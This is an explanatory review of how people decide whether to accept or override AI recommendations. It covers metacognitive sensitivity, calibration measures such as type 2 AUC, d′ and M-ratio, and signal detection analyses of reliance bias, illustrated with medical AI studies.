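# Metacognitive sensitivity and reliance bias in human decisions to accept or override AI recommendations

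## The choice to accept or override an AI recommendation

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. Developers have built such systems for doctors, lenders and courts, among others. Ideally, the person catches the AI's mistakes and the AI's recommendations correct some of the person's. This depends on what the person does when the two disagree.

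A radiology resident, a doctor in training, reads a mammogram and sees nothing worrying. She grades it 2 (benign) on BI-RADS, the scale radiologists use for breast images. The AI marks a region of the same image as highly suspicious. If she changes her grade to 4, the patient will probably have a biopsy. If she keeps the 2, nothing more happens, and she may have missed a cancer.

To choose well, the doctor would need to know how likely her own reading of this particular image is to be right, and how likely the AI's is. An AI that reads 90% of mammograms correctly may do much worse on the ones where a doctor disagrees with it, because those include every case that the AI alone got wrong. Since a missed cancer is worse than a needless biopsy, she might also sensibly follow the AI's recommendation to biopsy even while thinking it is probably mistaken. Most experiments count right and wrong answers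 without weighing how harmful each error would be.

The resident cannot look up the first number. What she has is a feeling of being more or less sure, which researchers call confidence and usually record on a rating scale. Judging one's own thinking in this way is metacognition. Suppose that two residents each read 100 mammograms and get 70 right. One is sure of nearly all the 70 and doubtful about nearly all the 30. The other reports being 70% sure every time. The second resident has perfect metacognitive calibration, since her level of confidence matches her rate of being right, but her confidence gives her no hint about which readings to give up when the AI disagrees. The first has high metacognitive sensitivity: her confidence separates her correct answers from her wrong ones. (A common score for this, the type 2 AUC, runs from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect separation.)

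### The two-stage experiment

Researchers' standard method for studying such choices is to have people answer twice. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a typical trial. A participant reads a profile of someone, makes a yes-or-no prediction about that person and rates their own confidence from 1 to 7. The participant then sees the AI's prediction with an explanation, and has to identify the features the explanation highlighted, as a check that they read it. Finally, the participant makes a second prediction and rates their confidence again.

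The first answer, given before the person sees the AI's advice, records what they would have decided alone. Comparing their first confidence ratings with their accuracy shows whether they knew when they were right. Any change between the two answers suggests how the advice affected them. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), 110 participants were right 55% of the time before they saw the AI's advice and 73% afterwards. The design, called the Judge-Advisor System, comes from research on advice in general, and most experiments in the field now use it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 collected the person's answer before showing the AI's.

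In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten residents graded 112 mammography examinations and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Four weeks later they saw the same images with the AI's output and their own earlier answers. They changed their grades more often when they had been unsure, in 23% of the readings they had given a confidence of 1 and under 4% of those they had given a 5. These changes were not reliably improvements. Of the 216 grades they changed, 131 moved closer to the verdict of two expert radiologists and 80 moved further away.

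### Agreement and reliance

Many systems in use show the recommendation together with the case, and some experiments do the same. Steyvers and Kumar (2023), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, call this the concurrent design. Its drawback is that when a doctor gives the same answer as the AI, researchers can't tell from the answer alone whether the doctor followed the recommendation or reached that answer unaided.

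Physicians who submit an AI's wrong diagnosis might have made the same mistake without the AI. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, the AI showed physicians a wrong diagnosis in 51 consultations, and they submitted it in 29 of them (57%). In other consultations, the AI ran in the background without showing its output, and physicians made the same mistake as the hidden AI in 19 of 47 cases (40%). Only the difference of about 16 points could come from seeing the suggestion, and with so few cases, even that could be chance.

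*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) describes a second use for collecting a person's first answer. With both that answer and the AI's prediction, researchers can calculate how well the best possible combination of the two would have performed and compare the actual decisions with that benchmark.

The two-stage design also has weaknesses. Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's recommendation may make people think harder, or cling to what they said. Steyvers and Kumar report that some studies found better decisions when the person answers first, and others found no difference. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a direct comparison by Filippo Pesapane's team in Milan, who secretly altered 30% of an AI's recommendations by one grade. Six breast radiologists followed the altered advice in 36% of cases when they saw it first. When they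 saw it after giving their own reading, they revised a correct reading towards it in 34% of cases. Answering first gave little protection here, though the two rates measure slightly different things and only six radiologists took part.

People also change their minds simply by looking again. Cîrlig and colleagues had no group that read the images twice without AI, so they could not tell how many of the changes would have happened anyway.

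### Four outcomes of a disagreement

When a question has two possible answers and the person and the AI disagree, one of them must be right. The person can switch or stay, and either choice can be right or wrong, which gives four outcomes. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025) reports counts for all four. In the study, 22 endoscopists judged whether videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet, showed cancerous or precancerous tissue. The counts below come from 1,034 decisions with AI support, each compared with the same doctor's decision without it.

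| Who was right at first | What the doctor did | Outcome | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | Switched to the AI's answer | Correct reliance on the AI | 86 |
| The AI | Kept their own answer | Under-reliance | 154 |
| The doctor | Kept their own answer | Correct self-reliance | 50 |
| The doctor | Switched to the AI's answer | Over-reliance | 20 |

Over-reliance means accepting a wrong recommendation, and under-reliance means rejecting a right one. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) calls these errors "detrimental adherence" and "detrimental overriding". Studies also differ on whether over-reliance includes cases where the advice changed nothing. In a further 79 decisions, the doctor and the AI were both wrong from the start and the doctor stayed wrong. Under the definition above, these are also over-reliance, and about ten of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review count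 such cases this way.

How often doctors appear to reject correct advice depends on which cases are counted. Roser and colleagues report that doctors disregarded correct advice in 16% of cases, but in most cases the doctor already agreed with the AI and had nothing to decide. Of the 240 cases in which the AI was right and the doctor's first answer was wrong, the doctor stayed wrong in 154, or 64%.

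The doctors were right in 69% of these decisions before seeing the AI's advice and in 74% after. The AI alone was right in 85%. So the advice helped, but the pair fell well short of complementarity, which requires the person and the AI together to be more accurate than either alone. Steyvers and Kumar point out that a pair can fall short because the person chooses badly between the two answers, or because combining the answers could not improve accuracy, as when one partner is far better and both tend to make the same mistakes. Here it could have improved accuracy, since a doctor who always chose the better of the two answers would have been right in 92% of the decisions.

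Roser and colleagues suggest that always following the AI's advice would have corrected about 16% more cases, but this figure omits 55 correct answers that the doctors gave against that advice and would have lost by following it. Accounting for those losses reduces the net gain to about 11 percentage points.

In 16 of the 122 changes of mind in this experiment, the doctor had first agreed with the AI and then switched to a different answer. The AI's advice can hardly have persuaded the doctor to switch. Some of these changes may reflect distrust of the AI, as the authors suggest for the 11 that abandoned a correct answer, and some may reflect normal variation between a first and second judgment.

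### Leaning one way

Reliance bias is a general tendency to accept advice, or to override it, whether or not the advice is right. It can lead a person to make many errors of one kind even if they can tell good advice from bad. Someone who accepts every recommendation will never under-rely, for example, so the counts of under-reliance and over-reliance errors each mean little without the other. Researchers use measures from signal detection theory to separate this bias from the ability to judge advice.

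Dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* strongly favoured their own answers. They switched to the AI's answer only 10% of the time when it was right and they were wrong, and kept their own answer 86% of the time when they were right and it was wrong. Because they rarely switched in either case, the 86% is weak evidence that they could tell when the AI was wrong. Participants in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, who were mostly nursing staff, accepted half of the wrong recommendations they saw. The two groups did different tasks, so the contrast may not be due to their professions.

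The bias towards accepting AI recommendations has an older name, automation bias, which comes from research on aviation, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. The review's clearest example is an experiment in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, in which Dratsch, Chen and colleagues showed 27 radiologists BI-RADS grades that supposedly came from a new AI. When the suggested grade was wrong, the share of mammograms graded correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

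An AI can also mislead people by failing to flag something. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had ten readers from the British breast screening service read 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with it. On cancers that the AI had failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. But on healthy breasts that the AI had marked by mistake, they did better with AI, clearing 39% instead of 21%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one such image, which six of the ten readers wrongly flagged without AI and only two flagged when they could see its three marks. A general tendency to accept the AI's marks would not produce that result, but the readers may have been reassured by the marks' low suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100.

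### Trust against self-confidence

In the 1990s, researchers studying operators of automated machinery proposed that people use an aid when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in themselves, and otherwise do the job by hand. On this view, an operator who ignores a good alarm either trusts it too little or overestimates their own skill.

Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, tested the rule on 80 students in Tel Aviv. The students picked out faulty products from pictures, first alone and then with an aid that showed a red or green cue. The researchers tuned the task so that an unaided person would be right about 80% of the time. The aid's cues were right 90% of the time for half the students and 70% of the time for the rest. Students rated their confidence after working alone and their trust in the aid after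 practising with it, both on a five-point scale.

Students with the weaker aid trusted it less than they trusted themselves (2.5 against 3.5), so by the rule they should have ignored it. They used it anyway, and did worse than they had alone. Students with the better aid trusted it about as much as themselves, although it was clearly superior. They did no better with it than without it unless the experimenters told them after each decision whether they had been right. Trust predicted how far students followed the green cues, while confidence predicted nothing. Wiczorek and Meyer concluded that the students were not comparing their trust in the aid with their confidence in themselves, and suggested that they treated the aid as a teammate whose judgment deserved some weight alongside their own.

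This was a fair test of the rule as a claim about people's overall attitudes. It is weaker evidence about single decisions, because each student gave one confidence rating for a block of 60 pictures. A student who was certain about half of them and guessing at the rest would have given a middling rating, and the experiment could not show whether that student relied on the aid for the guesses. The residents in Cîrlig and colleagues' study, who rated their confidence for every image, changed their answers far more often when they were unsure.

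If people do use their confidence case by case, it matters a good deal how well they know when they are right. It also matters whether continuous information about the AI helps them, such as a graded confidence score with each recommendation or a reliability figure that stays in view throughout the task. Many organisations plan to send an AI's doubtful cases to a human reviewer, but that reviewer may add little if they cannot tell their own good answers from their bad ones.

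## How researchers measure whether people know when they are right

Suppose someone answers five questions and rates their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. They rate their three correct answers 90, 80 and 60, and their two wrong answers 70 and 50.

Their average confidence is 70%, but they were right only 60% of the time, so they were overconfident by 10 points. That is a fault of calibration. To score their sensitivity, pair each correct answer with each wrong one, which makes six pairs. In five of them the correct answer has the higher rating. The exception is the correct answer rated 60, which falls below the wrong answer rated 70. Five out of six is 0.83, and this is the person's type 2 AUC. (A tied pair would count as half.)

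If the person took 10 points off every rating, their average overconfidence would disappear, but the AUC would stay the same because the order of the ratings would not change. Similarly, according to *Beyond Accuracy*, developers can often correct an AI's calibration after training by rescaling its confidence scores, but improving its sensitivity usually means changing the model or its training.

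Someone can have perfect sensitivity and very poor calibration. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives the example of someone who rates every correct answer 100% and every wrong answer 99%. A colleague who knew this habit could pick out all the mistakes, but one who took the ratings at face value would trust every answer.

Some studies report the Brier score, which combines the two qualities in a single figure. It is the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. In the example above, the score is 0.19, and subtracting 10 points from each confidence rating lowers it to 0.18. A person's Brier score can therefore improve without the person getting better at spotting their own mistakes.

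### The type 2 curve and the correlation

The name "type 2" comes from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people decide from uncertain evidence. Deciding whether a mammogram shows cancer is a type 1 judgment, while deciding whether that reading was right is a type 2 judgment.

Researchers usually define the type 2 AUC through a curve. They pick a cut-off, treat every answer rated at or above it as a confident one, and count how many correct and how many wrong answers qualify. Then they lower the cut-off and count again. The five answers above give these counts:

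| Cut-off | Correct answers at or above it | Wrong answers at or above it |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| 80 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| 70 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 2 |
| 60 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 2 |
| 50 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 |

Plotting the share of correct answers against the share of wrong ones gives the type 2 receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it is 0.83, the same value that counting pairs gives. If confidence were unrelated to whether an answer was right, the two shares would rise together along the diagonal and the area would be 0.5.

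Makers of medical AI often advertise an AUC too, but usually a different one. *Beyond Accuracy* explains that the ordinary AUC in machine learning measures how well a system separates positive cases from negative ones, such as breasts with cancer from healthy ones. An AI could do that very well and still be poor at identifying which of its own answers are wrong.

A simpler measure is the point-biserial correlation, which is the ordinary correlation between confidence and correctness, with a correct answer again coded as 1 and a wrong one as 0. For the five answers, it is 0.58. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) used it in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* to build artificial advisers for an experiment. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was about 0.7 for one adviser and about zero for another.

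The correlation depends on the distances between ratings as well as their order. Someone who rated three correct answers 100, 60 and 60 and two wrong ones 50 and 50 would have a perfect AUC of 1 but a correlation of only 0.62. The correlation is also less reliable when people use the scale in odd ways. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, imagine a shy person who rates nearly every answer low. This person may know quite well when they are right, but their ratings vary too little for the correlation to show it clearly. Fleming and Lau therefore prefer the AUC, which in theory does not depend on how high or low a person's ratings tend to be.

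### Measuring skill at the task with d′

A deeper problem with both measures is that they partly reflect how good the person is at the task. To separate task skill from metacognitive sensitivity, researchers need a measure of skill, and the standard one is d′ (pronounced "d-prime").

A radiologist reading a mammogram forms an impression of how suspicious it looks. Cancers look more suspicious on average, but some healthy breasts look worse than some cancers. Signal detection theory represents these impressions as two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for healthy breasts and one for cancers. The radiologist reports cancer whenever the impression passes a cut-off called the criterion. The distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations, is d′. When d′ is zero, the curves coincide and the radiologist can only guess.

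Nobody can observe the impressions, but two rates are enough to work out the distance. The hit rate is the share of cancers that the radiologist reports as cancer, and the false-alarm rate is the share of healthy breasts that they report as cancer. The formula is:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a proportion into the point on the standard bell curve with that proportion of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the centre. Half the area lies to the left of the centre, so z(50%) is 0. Similarly, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

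Take a radiologist who reports 84% of the cancers and 16% of the healthy breasts as cancer. Their d′ is 1 − (−1), or 2. A more cautious colleague reports only 50% of the cancers, but also only 2.3% of the healthy breasts. Since z(2.3%) is about −2, this colleague's d′ is 0 − (−2), which is also 2. The two are equally good at telling cancers from healthy breasts and differ only in how much suspicion they require before reporting one. If half the images showed cancer, the first would be right 84% of the time and the second 74%, so a comparison of their accuracy would have wrongly suggested a difference in skill. (Researchers can apply the same arithmetic to accepting and rejecting advice, where the criterion becomes a measure of reliance bias.)

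The formula gives no finite result for a radiologist who reports every cancer, because z(100%) is infinite. A common remedy, used in *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, is to add half a case to the relevant count.

### Meta-d′ and the M-ratio

Someone with a d′ of zero gets answers right only by luck and so, as Fleming and Lau point out, cannot tell their correct answers from their wrong ones. More skilled people guess less often, so they have more evidence to use when they judge their own answers.

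We can use the two bell curves to calculate how much type 2 AUC rises with accuracy. A person who has no lean towards either answer and whose confidence makes perfect use of the evidence would have a type 2 AUC of about 0.66 with a d′ of 1 (69% accuracy) and about 0.80 with a d′ of 2 (84% accuracy). The score rises because the person has better evidence, even though they are no better at judging themselves.

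Meta-d′ uses this relationship in reverse. It is the d′ that a perfect judge of their own answers would need to produce the confidence ratings a person gave. Suppose a radiologist has a d′ of 2 but a type 2 AUC of only 0.66. A perfect judge would need a d′ of just 1 to get that AUC, so the radiologist's meta-d′ is about 1. In practice, researchers fit meta-d′ to the whole pattern of ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives the M-ratio, here 0.5. A trainee with the same AUC but a d′ of 1 would have an M-ratio of 1, the best that someone with that evidence should be able to achieve. The M-ratio measures metacognitive efficiency, which researchers distinguish from metacognitive sensitivity.

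Two measures can rank the same results in opposite orders. Servajean and Servajean had three language models do two-option tasks and rate their confidence. Mistral-Medium-2508 had a higher M-ratio but a lower AUC when judging whether sentences came from speech or writing than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had when judging whether sentences were positive or negative. Mistral's AUC was lower because its d′ was lower.

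For a doctor deciding when to override an AI, the AUC is more relevant than the M-ratio. The trainee and the senior radiologist have equally informative confidence, and it doesn't matter to the patient that the trainee makes better use of weaker evidence. The M-ratio helps when researchers want to know why confidence is uninformative, or whether a training course improved people's self-knowledge or just their skill. For instance, *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* reports a meta-d′ of 0.13 for people guided by an AI and 0.09 for people guided by humans. Values so close to zero could mean that the participants judged their own accuracy badly, or that the task gave them very little evidence to judge by.

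### How far the scores can be trusted

Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on existing data from two-option visual tasks. He compared people's scores on easy and hard versions of the same task. Their ability to judge themselves should not have changed much between versions. On the easiest version, the AUC was higher by an average of 2.3 standard deviations, a very large difference, and the correlation was higher by 1.3. The M-ratio was only 0.2 lower.

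Rahnev also recoded people's ratings to make them look more or less confident overall. Raising the ratings increased the AUC by about 0.5 standard deviations, the correlation by 0.8 and the M-ratio by 0.3. The AUC is therefore less independent of a person's general confidence in practice than in theory.

The AUC also cannot be calculated for a person who gets everything right or everything wrong, because there are no pairs of right and wrong answers to compare. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, gave 704 people a six-question test on fractions and had to leave 303 of them out of the AUC analysis. The study's average AUC therefore describes only people who got some questions right and some wrong.

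Six questions also give little information about each remaining individual. Someone with five correct answers and one wrong one has only five pairs, so a single misplaced rating moves their AUC by 0.2. In Maier and colleagues' data, individual scores had a standard deviation of nearly 0.3, though chance and perfection are only 0.5 apart. Averages over large groups vary much less, so such a test can still show whether people in general have some self-knowledge.

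To find out how many answers a reliable measure needs, Rahnev split each person's answers into two halves and checked whether people who scored high on one half also scored high on the other. The correlation between the halves averaged 0.42 across the 17 measures with 50 answers and 0.86 with 100. He recommends at least 100 answers per person, and ideally 400 for studies of how people differ. Zonca and colleagues used fewer than he recommends, only 24 or 48 practice answers, to build an adviser meant to copy each participant's own accuracy and confidence.

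Scores also change from one day to the next. Even with 400 answers on each day, the day-to-day reliability of the M-ratio was only 0.42, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. That result comes from one sample of 70 people, but it is a reason to doubt that a single test can identify staff with good self-knowledge.

Researchers adopted the M-ratio largely because it was supposed to be independent of both skill and general confidence. Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, checked its independence from skill in a public database of confidence experiments with 6,912 participants. The M-ratio fell slightly as d′ rose. Some values were also implausible. Among people who had given at least 400 answers and performed clearly above chance, 2.4% had a negative M-ratio, which would mean they were more confident when wrong than when right, and 4% had one above 1.5. In studies with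 fewer than 200 answers per person, 10% were above 1.5. This is partly because the M-ratio is calculated by dividing by d′, so when d′ is close to zero, a small error in it can change the ratio greatly. Rahnev advises using tasks with a d′ above 1.

Rausch and Hellmann make a more basic objection in *Why we no longer trust in default measures of metacognitive efficiency*. They argue that the M-ratio controls for skill only if people form their confidence in one specific way, and other accounts of confidence are possible. If one of those is correct, two groups with the same self-knowledge could get different M-ratios just because one is more skilled. Rahnev accepts many of the criticisms but found no clearly better alternative, and he still recommends the M-ratio as a default, preferably alongside other measures.

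The M-ratio has a further limit that matters more for work with AI than for laboratory research, which is that real cases vary in difficulty. Mixing easy and hard cases inflates the M-ratio, because a doctor can score well by noticing which images are blurry. This is a problem for psychologists who want to isolate self-knowledge, and *The confidence-noise confidence-boost (CNCB) model of confidence rating data* presents a model designed partly to deal with it. But a doctor who notices that a case is hard has a good reason to consider the AI's answer.

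The other limit is that meta-d′ assumes a choice between two options, while a diagnosis may have dozens. Some researchers therefore treat "correct" and "incorrect" as the two options. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, did so for language models answering trivia questions, but then dropped the method because it derives d′ and meta-d′ from the same table of counts. Their ratio is therefore close to 1 no matter how well the model knows when it is right. Cacioli now measures what fraction of the uncertainty about whether an answer is correct disappears once its confidence rating is known. This measure works with any number of options, as does the type 2 AUC.

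### Knowing whether the AI is right

All of these scores measure how well people judge their own answers, but someone deciding whether to accept or override a recommendation also needs to judge the AI's answer.

When there are only two options and the person and the AI disagree, exactly one of them is right, so judging one's own answer also means judging the AI's. If a doctor has a 70% chance of being right in such a case, the AI has a 30% chance. Ranking these cases by how much she should trust herself also ranks them, in reverse, by how much she should trust the AI, so her AUC is the same for both judgments.

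This holds only if researchers measure her confidence and accuracy on the disputed cases, which can be very different from the rest. In Roser and colleagues' experiment, endoscopists' first answers were right 69% of the time overall, but in only 70 of the 310 cases (23%) where they disagreed with the AI. A doctor whose confidence matched her accuracy across all the videos could still have been badly overconfident on the ones where she had to choose. Her AUC might also mislead if it was high mainly because she was sure of the easy videos, where the AI agreed with her anyway.

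When there are three or more options, the person and the AI can both be wrong. For example, a resident might grade a mammogram 2 and the AI might suggest 4 when the correct grade is 3. Suppose a doctor is choosing between three diagnoses and thinks hers has a 40% chance of being right. The AI suggests a different one. If the AI's diagnosis has a 50% chance of being right, she should switch to it. If it has a 15% chance and the third diagnosis has a 45% chance, she should reject the AI's suggestion and reconsider the third. She is equally unsure of her own answer in both cases, so she can't use that doubt alone to decide whether to accept the AI's suggestion.

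*Beyond Accuracy* therefore treats the correctness of the person's answer and of the AI's as separate quantities, and has the person pick the answer more likely to be right. Zonca and colleagues measured people's beliefs about the two separately. Their participants judged the direction in which a cloud of dots was moving by marking any point on a circle, so the participant and the adviser could both be wrong or both be close enough to count as right. After working with each adviser, participants estimated their own average confidence when they were right and when they were wrong, then made the same two estimates for the adviser. Someone could know their own habits well without realizing that the adviser's confidence was meaningless.

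According to Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognitive sensitivity*, people often trust an AI's answer more when it comes with high confidence, even if the answer is wrong. When there are many possible answers, being good at judging when you are right protects you only partly against this, since a doctor who correctly doubts her own diagnosis may be more willing to accept a confident wrong one from the AI.

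## How reliance bias is separated from the ability to judge advice

The simplest way to describe how someone uses an AI's advice is to count how often they accept it. Suppose a reviewer and an AI disagree on 100 two-option cases, the AI is right in 60 of them, and the reviewer accepts its advice in 50. If the AI is right in all 50, the reviewer gets 90 cases right, because they also correctly keep their own answer in the other 40. A reviewer who tosses a coin each time also accepts the advice in about half the cases, but gets only about 50 right.

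Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people changed their answer after seeing its advice. Neither measure accounts for whether the advice was right. An over-reliance rate does, but it means little without an under-reliance rate. Thirteen experiments reported over-reliance and only eight reported under-reliance, so at least five reported over-reliance without under-reliance, the error most likely to grow when people become warier.

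Final accuracy can also mislead, because it can rise without people getting better at judging advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some saw only its verdict, while others also saw its separate assessments of the photographs and the technical specifications, with explanations. People with the fullest display were right in 67% of cases, against 62% for those who saw only the verdict. But they accepted more of both the correct advice (77% instead of 68%) and the wrong advice (65% instead of 56%). This raised their accuracy because the AI was usually right, and accepting all of its advice would have raised it further, to 75%.

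People had little chance to become more selective in this experiment because the researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right equally often whether its two assessments agreed or conflicted. Participants accepted more advice when they could see that the assessments agreed, but agreement did not indicate that the advice was more likely to be right, as it might in a real system.

Schoeffer et al. point out in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* that two changes to a system can raise accuracy equally even if one increases acceptance of advice and the other reduces it. The coin-tossing reviewer gets 50 cases right. Accepting 70% of the advice at random would raise that to 54. Accepting half of the correct advice and 40% of the wrong advice would also raise it to 54, but the reviewer would be accepting less advice than with a coin toss and choosing it slightly better.

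### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposed reporting two rates together. Both cover only cases in which either the person's first answer or the AI's advice is right, but not both.

Relative AI reliance = switches to the AI's correct answer ÷ all cases in which the AI was right and the person's first answer was wrong

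Relative self-reliance = correct first answers kept ÷ all cases in which the person's first answer was right and the AI was wrong

An ideal decision-maker would score 1 on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. The endoscopists in Roser and colleagues' experiment scored 0.36 on relative AI reliance (86 of 240 cases) and 0.71 on relative self-reliance (50 of 70).

The endoscopists rejected 71% of the wrong advice, but a person who accepted 30% of all advice at random would reject about 70% of it. That person would also accept about 30% of the correct advice. For anyone who accepts advice at random, the rate of accepting correct advice and the rate of rejecting wrong advice add up to about 1, whatever share they accept. A total above 1 means that the person accepts correct advice more often than wrong advice. The excess is the difference between the two acceptance rates, which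 is the simplest measure of advice discrimination. The endoscopists accepted 36% of the correct advice and 29% of the wrong advice, so their total was 1.07 and the excess was 0.07.

In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) had 46 people decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, with help from two AI tools. One tool was trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease. The other was trained mostly on dengue cases and suggested dengue too often. The researchers selected the cases so that each tool's advice was right exactly half the time. Participants averaged 0.55 for relative AI reliance and 0.58 for relative self-reliance with the balanced tool, and 0.12 and 0.75 with the dengue-prone tool.

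The total fell from 1.13 to 0.87, so the higher self-reliance does not show that people had become better at catching the AI's mistakes. They gave up 25% of their own correct answers when the AI was wrong and adopted only 12% of its correct answers when they were wrong. A likely reason is that the instructions had described dengue as very rare in Europe, so a correct suggestion of dengue seemed as far-fetched as a wrong one.

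Von Felten and colleagues classed 20 of the 46 participants as "collaborative" with the balanced tool because they scored above 0.33 on both rates. The researchers treated 0.33 as chance because there were three diseases. That threshold is too low, because someone who tossed a coin to decide whether to accept each piece of advice would score about 0.5 on both rates and count as collaborative.

When relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance move in opposite directions, the first explanation to consider is a change in people's willingness to accept advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance and lowered relative self-reliance, compared with explanations that only pointed to features of the case. The rise could be anywhere from 0.3 to 32.9 percentage points and the fall from 0.8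 to 19.8, so the estimates are too imprecise to show whether discrimination changed as well.

### Accepting advice as signal detection

Signal detection theory gives separate numbers for discrimination and bias. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, count accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm, again using only cases where the person and the AI disagree. The d′ for these two rates measures advice discrimination. The criterion, c, measures reliance bias:

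c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A negative c means the person leans towards accepting advice, and a positive c means they lean towards rejecting it. Researchers can calculate both c and sensitivity (d′) from Schemmer and colleagues' rates, because the hit rate is relative AI reliance and the false-alarm rate is 1 minus relative self-reliance.

Two reviewers each face the same 100 disagreements, in which the AI is right 60 times:

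| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted (out of 60) | 48 (80%) | 24 (40%) |
| Wrong advice accepted (out of 40) | 24 (60%) | 8 (20%) |
| Advice discrimination (d′) | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Reliance bias (c) | −0.55 | +0.55 |
| Correct final answers | 64 | 56 |

For reviewer A, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(60%) is 0.25. The difference is 0.59, and half the sum, with the sign reversed, is −0.55.

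A and B are equally good at telling correct advice from wrong advice, but B is more reluctant to accept any. B therefore accepts only a third as much wrong advice as A, and looks far more careful when judged by over-reliance alone. But B's reluctance leads to fewer correct decisions overall, because the AI is right more often than not. A reviewer who accepted everything without looking would get 60 right, compared with 64 for A and 56 for B.

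If the AI were right in only 40 of the disagreements, the scores would be reversed, with 56 for A and 64 for B. So c shows which way a person leans, but not whether leaning that way is a mistake. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the best value is:

best c = ln(share of advice that is wrong ÷ share that is right) ÷ d′

Here ln is the natural logarithm. With the AI right in 60% of disagreements and a d′ of 0.59, the best c is about −0.69, so A should accept slightly more advice. The gain would be tiny, because 64 correct answers is already about the most anyone with this d′ can expect. To do much better, A would have to learn to tell more accurately which advice is wrong.

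People in real experiments look more like B. Berger and colleagues analysed ten datasets containing over 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrests. When the AI disagreed with a person's own answer, it was right about 62% of the time. People accepted 34% of the correct advice and 20% of the wrong advice. These averages correspond to a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63, and they imply that people ended up right in 52% of disagreements. Always accepting would have given 62%. (For four of the datasets, different people had worked with and without AI, so the researchers had to estimate acceptance by comparing the groups.)

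Berger and colleagues compared this arrangement with one in which a second person, who has not seen the AI's advice, settles each disagreement. This person sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and 53% of the time when it was wrong. These rates give a d′ of 0.48, hardly better than before, but a c of −0.31. The share of disagreements settled correctly rises to about 62%. Berger and colleagues attribute people's poor results to both weak discrimination and reluctance to take advice. On these averages, though, nearly all of the second person's advantage comes from being less reluctant to side with the AI.

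The better remedy depends on the task. When people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, they were right 51% of the time alone and the AI was right 87% of the time, so they would have gained a lot just by accepting more advice. When they judged whether book reviews were positive or negative, they were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. Their bias on that task was already close to neutral, so they would have gained only by getting much better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

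General warnings to be careful are a common remedy for over-reliance, but they contain no information about which advice is wrong. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, ran four image-classification experiments in which the quality of the AI's advice dropped partway through. Participants told to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice critically did worse than those given neutral instructions.

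Estimating d′ and c for one person requires many disagreements, and most experiments produce few. Roser and colleagues' 22 endoscopists disagreed with the AI about 14 times each, and the doctor was right in only about three of those cases. Pooling everyone's answers provides more disagreements but can hide how individuals behave. Pooling A and B, for example, gives acceptance rates of 60% for correct advice and 40% for wrong advice, with a d′ of 0.51 and a c of zero. These values understate how well both reviewers discriminate and make both look unbiased.

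### Comparing people with a rational decision-maker

All of these measures score a decision by how the case turned out, so they can count a sensible decision as an error. If a doctor accepts advice that has a 95% chance of being right and it proves wrong, the usual count records over-reliance. The count also treats near-ties and clear mistakes alike. Rejecting correct advice is one case of under-reliance whether the advice had a 51% or a 95% chance of being right.

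In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues instead compare people with a hypothetical rational decision-maker. This decision-maker sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's, knows how likely each answer is to be right given that information, and always picks the answer more likely to be right.

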